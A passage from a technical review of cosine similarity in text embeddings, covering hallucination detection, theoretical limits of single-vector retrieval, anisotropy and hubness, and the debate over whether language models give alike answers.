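| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | six language models | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 biographies | 97% | 50% |

The swapped answers were easy to detect because they had little to do with the documents. They scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.11 for faithful answers. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for invented answers and 0.30 for faithful ones. To catch 95% of the invented answers, the threshold had to fall to 0.06, and every faithful answer scored above it. Sinha's explanation is that ChatGPT's invented answers keep the topic and style of a faithful answer and differ only in their facts.

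There are several reasons to treat the exact rates with caution. Sinha is the only author, and two of the rates rest on few faithful answers. The test included 65 from RAGTruth and can't have included more than about 19 from WikiBio, because 92% of WikiBio's 238 biographies contain errors. Sinha also says WikiBio scores run in the opposite direction to HaluEval scores, although the paper's own averages are higher for invented answers on both datasets.

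The experiment also doesn't isolate similarity as the cause. On HaluEval, the cosine score alone had a false positive rate of 100%, but so did the entailment score, which is meant to measure support rather than resemblance. The texts contain enough information to do better, since a language model judge wrongly flagged only 7% of faithful answers (11% in the paper's appendix) while catching 67% of invented ones. To catch the same share of invented answers, Sinha's combined score would wrongly flag about 78% of faithful ones, which is worse than chance.

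Li and Shi (2026) found the same problem in different data. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, they asked 36 language models about 4,685 people, software tools and other named things. Their measure, NameRank, is the share of models that recognise each one. A model counts as recognising something if its reply contains a specific, correct fact that the question didn't supply. Li and Shi also computed the cosine between each reply and a reference description. Excluding refusals, it averaged 0.88 for the 84,518 replies that showed recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 that didn't.

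The two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Li and Shi explain that an invented biography of a computer scientist is still about the scientist's field, so it resembles the real one. The difference of 0.08 shows that cosine carries some information about recognition. But the unrecognised replies include vague ones as well as invented ones, so the figures don't measure how well cosine detects invention alone.

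Frias tested an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a software library for building such chatbots. By default, the grader accepts an answer whose cosine similarity with a reference answer is at least 0.8. It accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

An apparent counterexample from Kersting and colleagues is weak. They had a small language model answer questions about US regulations without seeing the text, then measured the cosine distance between each question and answer and the closest pair of sentences in the regulations. This detected wrong answers with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 86% when the detector could leave half of the answers undecided. But 714 of the 829 answers were wrong, so flagging all of them would score about 93%.

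Together, these studies make it very likely that a high cosine similarity to a source or reference is poor evidence that an answer is correct. They don't establish a general error rate, because the rate depends on how closely the wrong answers resemble the right ones.

### One vector can return only some combinations of documents

Another argument applies even to encoders trained for relevance, because it concerns the format of the score. If every text gets one vector with a fixed number of coordinates, some combinations of documents may never come up together as the top results, whatever the query.

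Suppose four documents describe what Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev like, and six questions of the form "Who likes X?" each have a different pair of people as the correct answer. With two coordinates, vectors of length 1 lie on a circle, and the two documents closest to a query are always neighbours on it. Four points on a circle have only four neighbouring pairs, so two of the six questions will get a wrong result wherever we place the documents. With three coordinates, we can put the documents at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A query vector halfway between any two corners then returns exactly that pair, so all six questions get the right result.

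Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit. Suppose we want every possible set of k documents out of n to be the top results for some query, with each correct document scoring at least 2γ higher than every incorrect one. If all vectors have length 1 and d coordinates, then

(number of sets of k documents) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

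The proof bounds the number of query vectors that fit in the space. Any two different sets of k documents each contain a document that the other lacks. The query for the first set must score that set's document at least 2γ above the other, and the query for the second set must do the reverse. The difference between the two query vectors therefore has a dot product of at least 4γ with the difference between the two document vectors. The document difference has a length of at most 2, so the queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the dth power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the smaller balls fit.

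For a gap of 0.2 between correct and incorrect documents, the minimum numbers of coordinates are:

| Documents in the collection | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 coordinates, well above this limit for returning two or ten documents, but the true requirement is higher than the limit. For the four people above, the formula allows a single coordinate, although even two aren't enough. Weller and colleagues also optimised query and document vectors directly, without any text, until every pair of documents was the top result for its query. With 100 documents this took more than 18 coordinates, whereas the formula gives 4. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimate that 4,096 coordinates would suffice for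 every pair among about 250 million documents. That is a long way to extend the trend, and most of those pairs would never answer a real question.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, that the number of coordinates the best possible embeddings need grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. This is compatible with the table, where a collection 10,000 times as large needs only 7 more coordinates for pairs. But Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct a family of queries and documents for which single vectors need exponential size to rank every relevant document first, while several vectors per text need only polynomial size.

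#### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test whether real encoders run into such limits. It has 50,000 short documents that list what imaginary people like, and 1,000 simple queries such as "Who likes quokkas?", each with exactly two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a group of 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

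The best encoders struggled to find 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. In a smaller version with only the 46 documents, the best encoder put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the top two. Plain keyword search was almost perfect on the full version, though it did worse than most encoders when the documents used synonyms. Training an encoder on similar examples with different likes raised the share of correct documents it placed in the top ten from near zero to only 2.8%.

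These failures don't follow from the theorem. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, 12 coordinates were enough for the 46 documents, while the encoders had hundreds or thousands. They acknowledge that the results on the small version suggest other weaknesses.

A rough calculation supports this for the full version. Suppose each liked thing had its own random direction in 768 dimensions, and a document's vector were the sum of the directions for its 50 likes. The cosine between a query and a correct document would average 1/√50 = 0.14, while the cosines with incorrect documents would typically deviate from 0 by 0.036. A correct document would then reach the top 100 out of 50,000 about 85% of the time. This crude scheme would do far better than the encoders did, so the encoders must represent the lists in some less useful way.

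*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, fine-tuned on 70% of LIMIT's queries, found all the correct documents for those queries but only 6.8% for the rest, although it had seen every correct document during training. A model that keeps a vector for every token found 99.8%.

Wikum and colleagues also measured the best any query encoder could do with the existing document vectors. For each query, they searched directly for the vector that best ranked the correct documents above all others. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these ideal query vectors found at least 95% of the correct documents, while the actual encoders rarely found more than 50%. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, the fine-tuned Qwen model found 98% of the correct documents for training queries and 25% for new ones.

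These encoders are therefore not limited by their number of coordinates. But the result doesn't show that the document vectors contain the right information, because 50,000 random document vectors with 768 coordinates would also pass the test on LIMIT. The sum of any two has a dot product of about 1 with each of them and nearly 0 with the rest. Wikum and colleagues conclude that the hard part is learning to encode queries. To show that this can be hard in principle, they construct an artificial task that a small network could solve perfectly but that a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to learn.

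LIMIT supports the third view in one respect. All 50,000 documents are lists of things that people like, so as whole texts they resemble a query such as "Who likes quokkas?" about equally. Relevance depends on a single item in the list. An encoder can therefore represent the general character of every document well and still fail to find the two relevant ones.

### Relevance depends on direction and purpose

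The most basic objection to similarity is that cosine is symmetric, since cos(u, v) = cos(v, u), but relevance is not. A passage that gives the date of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's collapse answers a question about that date, but the question doesn't answer anything for a reader of the passage. If an encoder processes questions and passages in the same way, an exact copy of the question will have a cosine of 1 with it, the maximum, so no answer can score higher than the copy.

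Relevance also depends on what the asker wants. In the earlier table, a duplicate filter and someone looking for the date need different passages. Weller and colleagues mention a case from BRIGHT in which the relevant documents for a programming problem are other problems that share a subtask with it, such as one that calls for the same technique. Two such problems may describe completely different situations. Each pair of texts has a single fixed cosine, which can't be right for all of these purposes.

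Developers of embedding models have a good reply, which is that the software doesn't have to encode both texts in the same way. If f encodes queries and g encodes documents, the score for query a and document b is

cos(f(a), g(b))

and this can differ from cos(f(b), g(a)). Training on questions and matching passages, as with EmbeddingGemma, makes the cosine a learned relevance score, and "similarity" is then only the name of the formula.

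Instructions extend this idea to several purposes. Many recent embedding models let users put an instruction, such as "Retrieve text based on user query", before the query but not the documents. Changing the instruction should move the query's vector towards different documents, so one stored set of document vectors can serve many tasks. The symmetry of cosine similarity is no obstacle in principle, but the models still have to learn what the instructions mean.

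#### Do the models follow their instructions?

*Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested eight embedding models with about 50 instructions, some suited to the task and some not, including a string of random keystrokes. On a set of science questions, this string was among the best-performing instructions for Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the stronger models. In seven of the eight models, instructions tended to score better the less they moved the query's vector. A model can therefore score higher on standard tests when its instructions have almost no effect.

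The reason may be that the collections in these tests contain only possible answers. If nothing else in the collection resembles the question, a model can find the answer by similarity alone. Myntti and colleagues therefore had a language model paraphrase every question and added the paraphrases to the collection as distractors. A model that has learned to retrieve answers should not retrieve the paraphrases.

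The table shows how often Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the correct passage first for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset. The second row shows results for the same model after further training that sometimes used paraphrases of the question as negatives.

| Model | Passages only | With unrelated questions added | With paraphrases added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 72.4% | 68.5% | 1.4% |
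| After training with paraphrases as negatives | 70.6% | 70.2% | 47.0% |

The original model almost always ranked a paraphrase of the question above the answer, although its instruction was to find the answer. Adding the same number of unrelated questions did little harm, so the larger collection wasn't the problem. The answer was still among the first five results for 77.8% of questions, compared with 91.8% without the paraphrases.

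This is strong evidence that the model had learned resemblance as well as relevance, and that resemblance outweighed relevance when the two conflicted. How much this matters depends on the collection. An encyclopedia contains few paraphrases of its readers' questions, but a help forum or chat archive may contain many.

The second row supports the developers' reply. Further training restored much of the lost accuracy, with little effect on ordinary retrieval or a broad set of other tasks. As a control, Myntti and colleagues trained the model on the same data without paraphrases as negatives, and its accuracy with paraphrases in the collection did not improve. Two of the eight original models also did well on a similar translation test. When the collection contained English paraphrases of the English query, multilingual-e5-large-instruct still ranked the correct translation first in up to 95%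 of cases, compared with 99% without the paraphrases.

The third view is therefore too strong if it means that a cosine can only measure resemblance. But a model is unlikely to rank paraphrases of a question low unless its training included such paraphrases as wrong answers. The same applies to sufficiency. To rank the full date of the bridge's collapse above a passage that gives only the month and year, a model would probably need training examples in which an incomplete answer counts as wrong. Myntti and colleagues' paraphrases contain no answer at all, so learning to reject them doesn't teach a model to tell a partial answer from a complete one.

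## Does crowding make cosine rank texts wrongly?

If every vector contained the same shared part and the individual parts were equally long, crowding would squeeze the cosines into a narrower range without changing how the pairs rank. Calibration would then be enough, which is the second view. The ranking can change when texts differ along the direction that dominates the vectors.

### How a dominant direction reverses the order

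Suppose a question has the vector q = (5, 1) and two passages have the vectors A = (1, 1) and B = (5, −1). Their cosines with the question are

cos(q, A) = (5 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√26 × √2) = 6 / 7.21 = 0.83

cos(q, B) = (5 × 5 + 1 × (−1)) / (√26 × √26) = 24 / 26 = 0.92

Cosine ranks B first, although A matches the question exactly on the second coordinate and B has the opposite value. If we divide every first coordinate by 5, A still scores 0.83 but B drops to 0, so A ranks first. Calibrating the original scores can't reverse the ranking this way.

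Whether cosine ranks the texts wrongly depends on what the two coordinates represent, so we can only tell whether dominant directions cause errors in practice by comparing cosine's rankings with human judgements.

### Metrics that limit the largest coordinates

One way to look for such errors is to keep the vectors and replace cosine with a metric that gives large coordinates less influence. For example, if q = (12, 1, 2, 3, 4), A = (5, 1, 2, 3, 4) and B = (12, 4, 3, 2, 1), then A matches q on every coordinate except the large first one, while B matches q only on the first.

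| Metric | A | B | Closer to q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 0.92 | 0.94 | B |
| Euclidean distance | 7 | 4.5 | B |
| Manhattan (L1) distance | 7 | 8 | A |
| Canberra distance | 0.41 | 1.6 | A |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0 | A |

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. Euclidean distance squares them first, so one difference of 7 outweighs several small ones. Canberra distance divides each difference by the sum of the two coordinates' absolute values, so a difference of 7 between 12 and 5 counts for less than a difference of 3 between 4 and 1. Rank correlation applies the Spearman formula to the coordinates of two vectors. It uses only their order, so it doesn't matter how far the first coordinate, which is the largest in all three vectors, is above the rest.

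Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other metrics on 19 encoders, from small sentence encoders to language models with seven billion parameters. The seven datasets contained sentence pairs with similarity ratings, paraphrase labels or labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. Nine encoders counted as anisotropic because a single coordinate held more than 1% of their variance. The table shows how much each metric's Spearman correlation with the human labels differed from cosine's.

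| Metric | Nine anisotropic encoders | Ten other encoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Fractional distance (p = 0.5) | +0.034 | −0.001 |
| Manhattan distance (p = 1) | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance (p = 2) | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Chebyshev distance (p = ∞) | −0.115 | −0.042 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

Choosing the best alternative to cosine for each encoder and dataset raised the correlation by 0.055 on the anisotropic encoders and by 0.001 on the others. Part of the 0.055 gain comes from picking the best measure after seeing the results, but using rank correlation as the only alternative gained nearly as much.

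The four distances with a value of p belong to one family, which raises each coordinate difference to the power p and adds up the results. A higher p gives large differences more weight, and Chebyshev distance uses only the largest. On the anisotropic encoders, results get steadily worse as p rises, as we would expect if a few large coordinates outweighed useful information in the others.

The gain is modest in absolute terms, but cosine's correlation averaged only 0.324 on these encoders. For GPT-2, the most anisotropic encoder, the best alternative raised the correlation by 0.148, or 59%. Vector length doesn't explain the gains, because they were almost the same after Parupudi scaled every vector to length 1.

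Rank correlation is easy to add to an existing search system. The system replaces each vector's coordinates with their ranks and subtracts the average rank from each. The cosine between two of the new vectors is then the rank correlation between the original two. Unlike whitening, this needs no sample of texts.

### Is the geometry responsible?

Encoders with a larger share of their variance in the top coordinate tended to gain more from switching metrics. Across the 19 encoders, the rank correlation was 0.86 and the linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2. Cosine also tended to perform poorly on the encoders with the largest gains, so Parupudi checked whether the alternatives simply help wherever cosine does badly. The linear correlation was still 0.93 after adjusting for how well cosine performed.

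Baseline similarity was a weaker predictor, with a linear correlation of 0.69. E5-large and its multilingual version have high baselines but no dominant coordinate, and other metrics did no better than cosine on them. This fits Tacheny's finding that e5-base orders pairs well despite its high cosine scores. However, none of the 19 metrics subtracts the mean vector, so the comparison can't rule out ranking errors caused by the mean.

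Training and geometry usually go together, but they came apart in two of the encoders:

- E5-Mistral-7B had contrastive training, but its top coordinate still holds 2.6% of the variance. Alternative metrics helped it.
- Multilingual BERT is a raw encoder, but its top coordinate holds only 0.5%. Alternative metrics did not help it.

Parupudi concludes that geometry determines which metric works best, regardless of training. Two encoders are weak evidence for that, especially since multilingual BERT is similar to ordinary BERT, whose top coordinate holds 1.5% and whose IsoScore is almost the same (0.064, compared with 0.068). The nine anisotropic encoders provide better evidence, because the top coordinate's share still predicted the gain among them, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

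The more direct test was to remove the dominant directions and see whether cosine improved. On the anisotropic encoders, removing one direction raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing ten raised it to 0.417. The best alternative's advantage over cosine fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced it by only about 10%. For GPT-2, removing the top ten directions reduced the advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, but removing random ones increased it to 0.21.

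This is strong evidence that crowding makes cosine rank texts wrongly under raw encoders. The control rules out a general benefit from having fewer dimensions. It doesn't show exactly what was wrong with the top ten directions, because they hold far more of the variance than ten random directions out of 768, which together hold only about 1.3% on average. But cosine's agreement with people improved on all nine encoders, so the top directions were hurting that agreement more than helping it.

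Crowding is only part of the problem with these encoders. Cosine's correlation on the ten other encoders averaged 0.602. Removing ten directions closed only about a third of the gap between the two groups, although the groups differ in much more than geometry.

On those ten encoders, the same removal lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014. Rank correlation, Canberra distance and Manhattan distance depend on the choice of axes, so they can limit the effect of one large coordinate but may miss a dominant direction spread across many coordinates. The removal test would have detected such a direction, but on average the top directions of the well-spread encoders carried useful information.

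Parupudi also tested calibration by fitting a non-decreasing function to each metric's scores. The metrics then differed much less in how close their scores came to the human labels, with the standard deviation of their mean squared errors falling from 0.052 to 0.0025. The second view is therefore right that a metric's raw values are a poor reason to prefer it. But calibration can't produce the gains in ranking, which need a different metric or different vectors.

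The texts in these datasets are short and mostly English, and none of the tasks involves finding passages that answer a question. The results are weak evidence about long documents, where differences in length could create a dominant direction that doesn't show up in short sentences.

### Evidence that anisotropy is harmless or useful

Other researchers found that anisotropy does no harm or even helps, usually in tasks that don't rank texts by cosine. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks, adding a term to the training loss:

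loss = task loss + λ(1 − IsoScore*)

A positive λ pushes the token vectors towards an even spread, and a negative λ does the opposite. A negative λ gave higher scores than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task. The gains were small, at most about 1.2 points, and the method had more settings to tune than ordinary fine-tuning. Across different values of λ, though, scores tended to be lower when the vectors were more evenly spread.

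The paper compared this with a penalty on the average cosine, which moved the mean of the vectors towards zero but left them highly anisotropic. That penalty lowered scores in 20 of the 27 combinations. Reducing either defect therefore seems to help little when fine-tuning adapts the whole model to a task.

These results are compatible with Parupudi's because the models answer through a trained output layer, which, unlike cosine, can learn to ignore a dominant direction. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* shows that anisotropic vectors can hold useful information and that anisotropy can even help training, but it doesn't test whether cosine similarity reflects that information.

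In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) give a mathematical reason why anisotropy might help. A classifier works best when vectors with the same label are close together and far from the others. They argue that an even spread requires every pair of vectors to be far apart, so isotropic vectors can't form clear clusters.

This is not true in general. Three equally large, tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane have the same variance in every direction, so their IsoScore is 1, yet the clusters are clearly separated. The mistake in the derivation is to equate isotropy with maximum total distance, because IsoScore doesn't change when we scale up all the distances by the same factor.

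Sorting texts into a few categories does favour anisotropy, and this weaker version of the claim covers most practical cases. A set of k very tight clusters varies along at most k − 1 directions, so with ten clusters in 768 dimensions, the participation ratio can't exceed 9 and the IsoScore can't exceed about 0.01.

Mickus and colleagues observed this conflict when they trained sentence and word vectors directly on four classification tasks. As the clusters became clearer, IsoScore fell, with linear correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Ait-Saada and Nadif, which found that highly anisotropic vectors gave good results for clustering texts.

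The same paper predicts that clusters will make ranking worse, because cosine drops abruptly at the edge of a cluster. For example, if the vectors in a multilingual collection cluster by language, it can be harder to match a question with an answer in another language. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) also concludes from earlier work that the best degree of isotropy may depend on the task. The finding that anisotropy helps classification is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless for search.

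### Different vectors can contain the same information

Nastase and Merlo (2025) challenge cosine in a different way in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*. Using BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra, they represented each sentence in three ways: by the average of its token vectors, by the vector of the special first token, and by the vector of a random token. They then trained simple classifiers on these vectors for 216 language tasks.

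In Electra and DeBERTa, the first-token vector was nearly perpendicular to the average of the token vectors, but the two vectors performed about equally well on most types of task. In RoBERTa, they had a very high cosine but performed quite differently. So the cosine between two representations of a sentence did not reliably indicate whether they were equally useful.

They also trained a network to recognise the order of phrases in a sentence from one kind of vector, then tested it on another. With Electra's vectors, this worked across all three kinds, so the vectors seem to encode phrase structure in much the same way even though they are nearly perpendicular.

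Both results could be explained by vectors having a large part that is the same for every sentence. Suppose the first-token vector is m₁ + x and the average is m₂ + x, where only x depends on the sentence. Let m₁ and m₂ have length 3, let x have length 1, and let all three be at right angles to each other. The two vectors then contain the same information about the sentence, but their cosine is 1/10. If they had the same m but unrelated sentence-dependent parts, their cosine would be 9/10. Nastase and Merlo didn't test this explanation.

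The experiment doesn't measure ranking errors, because a search engine never compares a first-token vector with an average, only two texts that the encoder has processed in a compatible way. If we rotated one whole set of vectors by a right angle, each vector would be perpendicular to its original, but the cosines within the set would stay the same, and so would the rankings.

### Distance concentration

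Scores can also end up close together when vectors are spread evenly. The distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, a phenomenon called distance concentration. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives that for vectors with m independent coordinates, the standard deviation of the distance divided by its average is approximately

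σ / (2μ√m)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the squared difference in one coordinate. For coordinates with a standard normal distribution, this is 0.71/√m. Distances therefore typically vary by 22% around their average in 10 dimensions but by only 2.6% in 768.

The gap between the best and second-best cosine also shrinks, so a smaller error in the vectors can swap their order. Lopez Fune simulated this with 500 points from each of seven distributions, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As dimensions increased, small disturbances changed the nearest neighbours more often. Standardising the coordinates removed the high average cosines of distributions with a nonzero mean, but the concentration remained. Methods that reduce crowding therefore can't be expected to remove distance concentration.

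It is doubtful how far this applies to text, because a search engine looks for a passage related to the question, and random points have no such match. If real matches keep their scores as dimensions are added, concentration makes them easier to find. For example, if a matching passage has a cosine of 0.3 and unrelated ones score around 0, the match is 3 standard deviations above them in 100 evenly used dimensions and more than 8 in 768.

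Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, ask why vector search works so well in practice. They use an existing criterion based on the relative variance of the distance δ between a query and a document:

relative variance = Var(δ) / (average δ)²

If this falls to 0 as dimensions increase, the nearest and farthest documents become almost equally distant, and the search is unstable. Otherwise, the search is stable for a large enough collection.

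In a test on a million artificial vectors, two common search indexes missed more of the true nearest neighbours as the number of dimensions increased, if each coordinate was random. When the vectors formed five clusters, the indexes kept finding the true neighbours. The kind of structure that lowers IsoScore can therefore make a collection easier to search.

Lakshman and colleagues tested real text with ColBERT, a retrieval model that keeps a vector for every token. On five datasets, the farthest token vector was at least 1.9 to 2.6 times as far from the query vector as the nearest. A million independent random points spread evenly over a sphere in 768 dimensions would give a ratio of only about 1.2, so real token vectors are clearly not distributed like such points.

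This makes distance concentration an unlikely explanation for most of cosine's failures, but it doesn't show that the rankings are right. The ratio compares the nearest vector with the farthest, while a ranking error usually involves two texts with similar scores. Recall in the index experiment measures whether the index finds the nearest vectors, not whether their texts are relevant.

### Hubs

Crowding can also disturb rankings through hubness, an imbalance in which some documents appear among the nearest neighbours of a great many queries while others almost never do. Lopez Fune found that hubness increased with the number of dimensions in all the simulated distributions.

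A shared direction produces hubs when some documents align with it more closely than others. If every vector has length 1, a document's average cosine with all queries is its dot product with the mean query vector, so a document close to that mean scores higher on every query. Suppose a document's cosines with unrelated queries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.036, and one document among 10,000 has an average 0.1 higher than the rest. That document reaches the top ten for more than a third of unrelated queries, compared with one in a thousand for an ordinary document.

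Calibration can't remove this bonus, but subtracting the mean query vector from each query removes it, because every document's average dot product with the centred queries is then 0. The mean can therefore cause ranking errors even when no single direction dominates the variance.

*HypRAG* (2026), which presents a retriever that works in curved, hyperbolic space, reports severe hubness on real text. It tests different ways of pooling on 100,000 web passages and 6,980 search queries. When each text's single vector came from the special first token, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any top ten. Random selection would leave out about half, because the queries provide only 69,800 places for 100,000 passages. In this test, about 2,550 passages filled all the places, appearing 27 times each on average.

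Averaging the token vectors in ordinary space also produced severe hubness, with four times the skewness of the paper's own pooling method. These figures show that hubness can be a serious problem in text search, but not how common it is among current embedding models or how many of the missing passages were relevant to a query.

### A test on current retrieval models

In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) measured the geometry of 27 embedding models, including Qwen3, Gemini and OpenAI models, on 11 retrieval datasets. They trained a model to predict retrieval quality from measures such as IsoScore, average cosine and effective rank, and found that a combination of measures predicted it better than any single one.

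For each model, Rottach and colleagues also compared the surroundings of the 100 documents it retrieved most often with those of the 100 it retrieved least often. Again, a combination of geometric measures predicted which documents were easy to retrieve better than single measures did. Geometry is therefore related to search results in current models. But the models also differ in size, training data and architecture, so comparing them can't show that the geometry causes the errors.

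A better test would change the geometry within each model and leave everything else alone:

1. Choose current retrieval models with different baselines and different shares of variance in their top directions.
2. Embed collections in which people have judged the relevance of several passages for each question. Include documents of several thousand words as well as short passages.
3. Estimate the mean query, the mean document and the top directions from separate texts of the same kind.
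4. Rank the candidates for each question by cosine before and after centring, after removing the top directions, and by rank correlation. Remove random directions as a control.
5. Count how often a relevant passage overtakes an irrelevant one or falls behind it, and record the lengths of both and how often each appears in the results for other questions.

If crowding causes many of the errors, the repairs should correct far more pairs than they make wrong, especially where the irrelevant passage is a hub or differs from the relevant one along a top direction. If only the scale is wrong, the repairs should change the scores but correct few pairs. Errors that remain after the repairs would suggest that the vectors lack the necessary information, or that the encoder learned resemblance instead of relevance.

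Ren and colleagues' experiments partly address this question. Removing the mean's direction improved retrieval little outside one family of models, so crowding is probably a minor cause of ranking errors on ordinary benchmarks for most fine-tuned models.

Long documents could change that, because pooling can move their vectors towards the mean and so raise their cosine scores on every query. In Jina AI's data the increase was small, but the documents were short, and current retrieval models often embed texts many times longer.

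## Do different answers to one question look alike to an embedding model?

Even a fine-tuned encoder with little crowding can give very different texts a high cosine similarity if they answer the same question. This problem is central to a dispute over whether language models all give similar answers, because much of the evidence is the cosine similarity between those answers.

### The claim that language models answer alike

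In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as for jokes, poems and gift ideas. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 language models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They then embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarities between answers within each set of 50.

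The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the sets. Answers from different models were also similar, with average cosines of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the models. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models repeat both themselves and each other, and warned that this could make human thought more uniform. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

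### What answers with different ideas score

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to using random pairs of texts as the reference distribution. One pair consists of a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, which share no topic, vocabulary or format. Two answers to the same prompt usually share all three, whether models or people wrote them, so they will score far above 0.2 even if their ideas have nothing in common.

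A fairer baseline is the cosine similarity between answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this baseline in two ways, using answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 of the models.

*Clustering* used the HDBSCAN algorithm to look for dense groups among the answers' vectors for each of 50 prompts. For 34 prompts the result was unusable, for example because more than half of the answers belonged to no group, so a second algorithm divided the answers into five groups. Schaeffer and colleagues then compared only answers from different groups. This comparison is partly circular because the groups and the cosines come from the same vectors. However, dividing the answers into three or eight groups instead of five barely changed the median cosine, which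 stayed between 0.715 and 0.728.

*Labelling* covered 15 prompts. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, read 100 answers to each prompt and labelled each with one core idea. It used only the text, so the labels don't depend on the embedding. Schaeffer and colleagues then compared answers with different labels.

| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
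| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all answers (Jiang and colleagues) | not reported | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test of min-p, a sampling method meant to make answers more varied. The figures were at least as high with ordinary sampling.

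A cosine of 0.8 is therefore very rare for answers to different prompts but fairly common for different answers to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the 0.1 to 0.2 range "not a matched baseline" in an October 2026 revision.

### What remains of the claim

Answers to the same prompt still exceeded a cosine of 0.8 about two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did (61% compared with 32% or 20%). The exact ratio is uncertain because these percentages may count different things. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of "response pairs", but their chart counts queries by average similarity. If the 61% is also a share of queries, the closest comparison is the share of prompts whose typical different-idea cosine exceeds 0.8, which was 22% with clustering and 7% (one prompt out of 15) with labels. The ratio would then be about 3 or 9.

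Some gap was bound to appear, though, even in people's answers, because some answers to almost any prompt repeat an idea. The warning about human thought depends on whether models repeat ideas more often than people do, which neither team measured. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

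Better evidence of repetition comes from classifying the metaphors directly, without cosine. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each of 2,150 metaphors from the 43 models compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, and a thief came second at 4.5%. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, rivers and weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The models clearly favour one metaphor, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models could be reproducing a human habit. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models.

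Another measurement in *Artificial Hivemind* has no reference distribution. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each query, 50 from each of 25 models, and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. If each model's answers formed a separate cluster, all 50 would come from one model. If a model's identity had no effect on similarity, a random 50 would exclude any given model with probability about 0.125, so we would expect 25 × 0.875 = 21.9 models. Eight is between the two, but nobody knows how many of 25 independent writers would be represented in the same test.

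### Why repairing the vectors would not help

The high scores for different answers don't come from a raised baseline, because unrelated answers score only about 0.11 under the same encoder. Suppose every vector has length 1 and contains a shared part m with a squared length of 0.11, at right angles to the rest. Subtracting m changes a cosine s to

(s − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11)

so a pair at 0.70 falls only to 0.66. Centring can do much more for a raw encoder with a high baseline, but here there is almost nothing for it to remove.

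A dominant direction is also an unlikely cause, because it would give many unrelated pairs a high cosine, and only about one in 2,000 unrelated pairs scores above 0.8. The encoder's whole scale doesn't seem to be saturated either, since its scores vary widely when the prompts differ.

The remaining explanation is that answers to one prompt share a topic and a form, such as a one-sentence metaphor or a short blurb. A model's style seems to matter little when answers don't share a topic. The median cosine between answers to different prompts was 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. Style could matter more among answers on the same topic.

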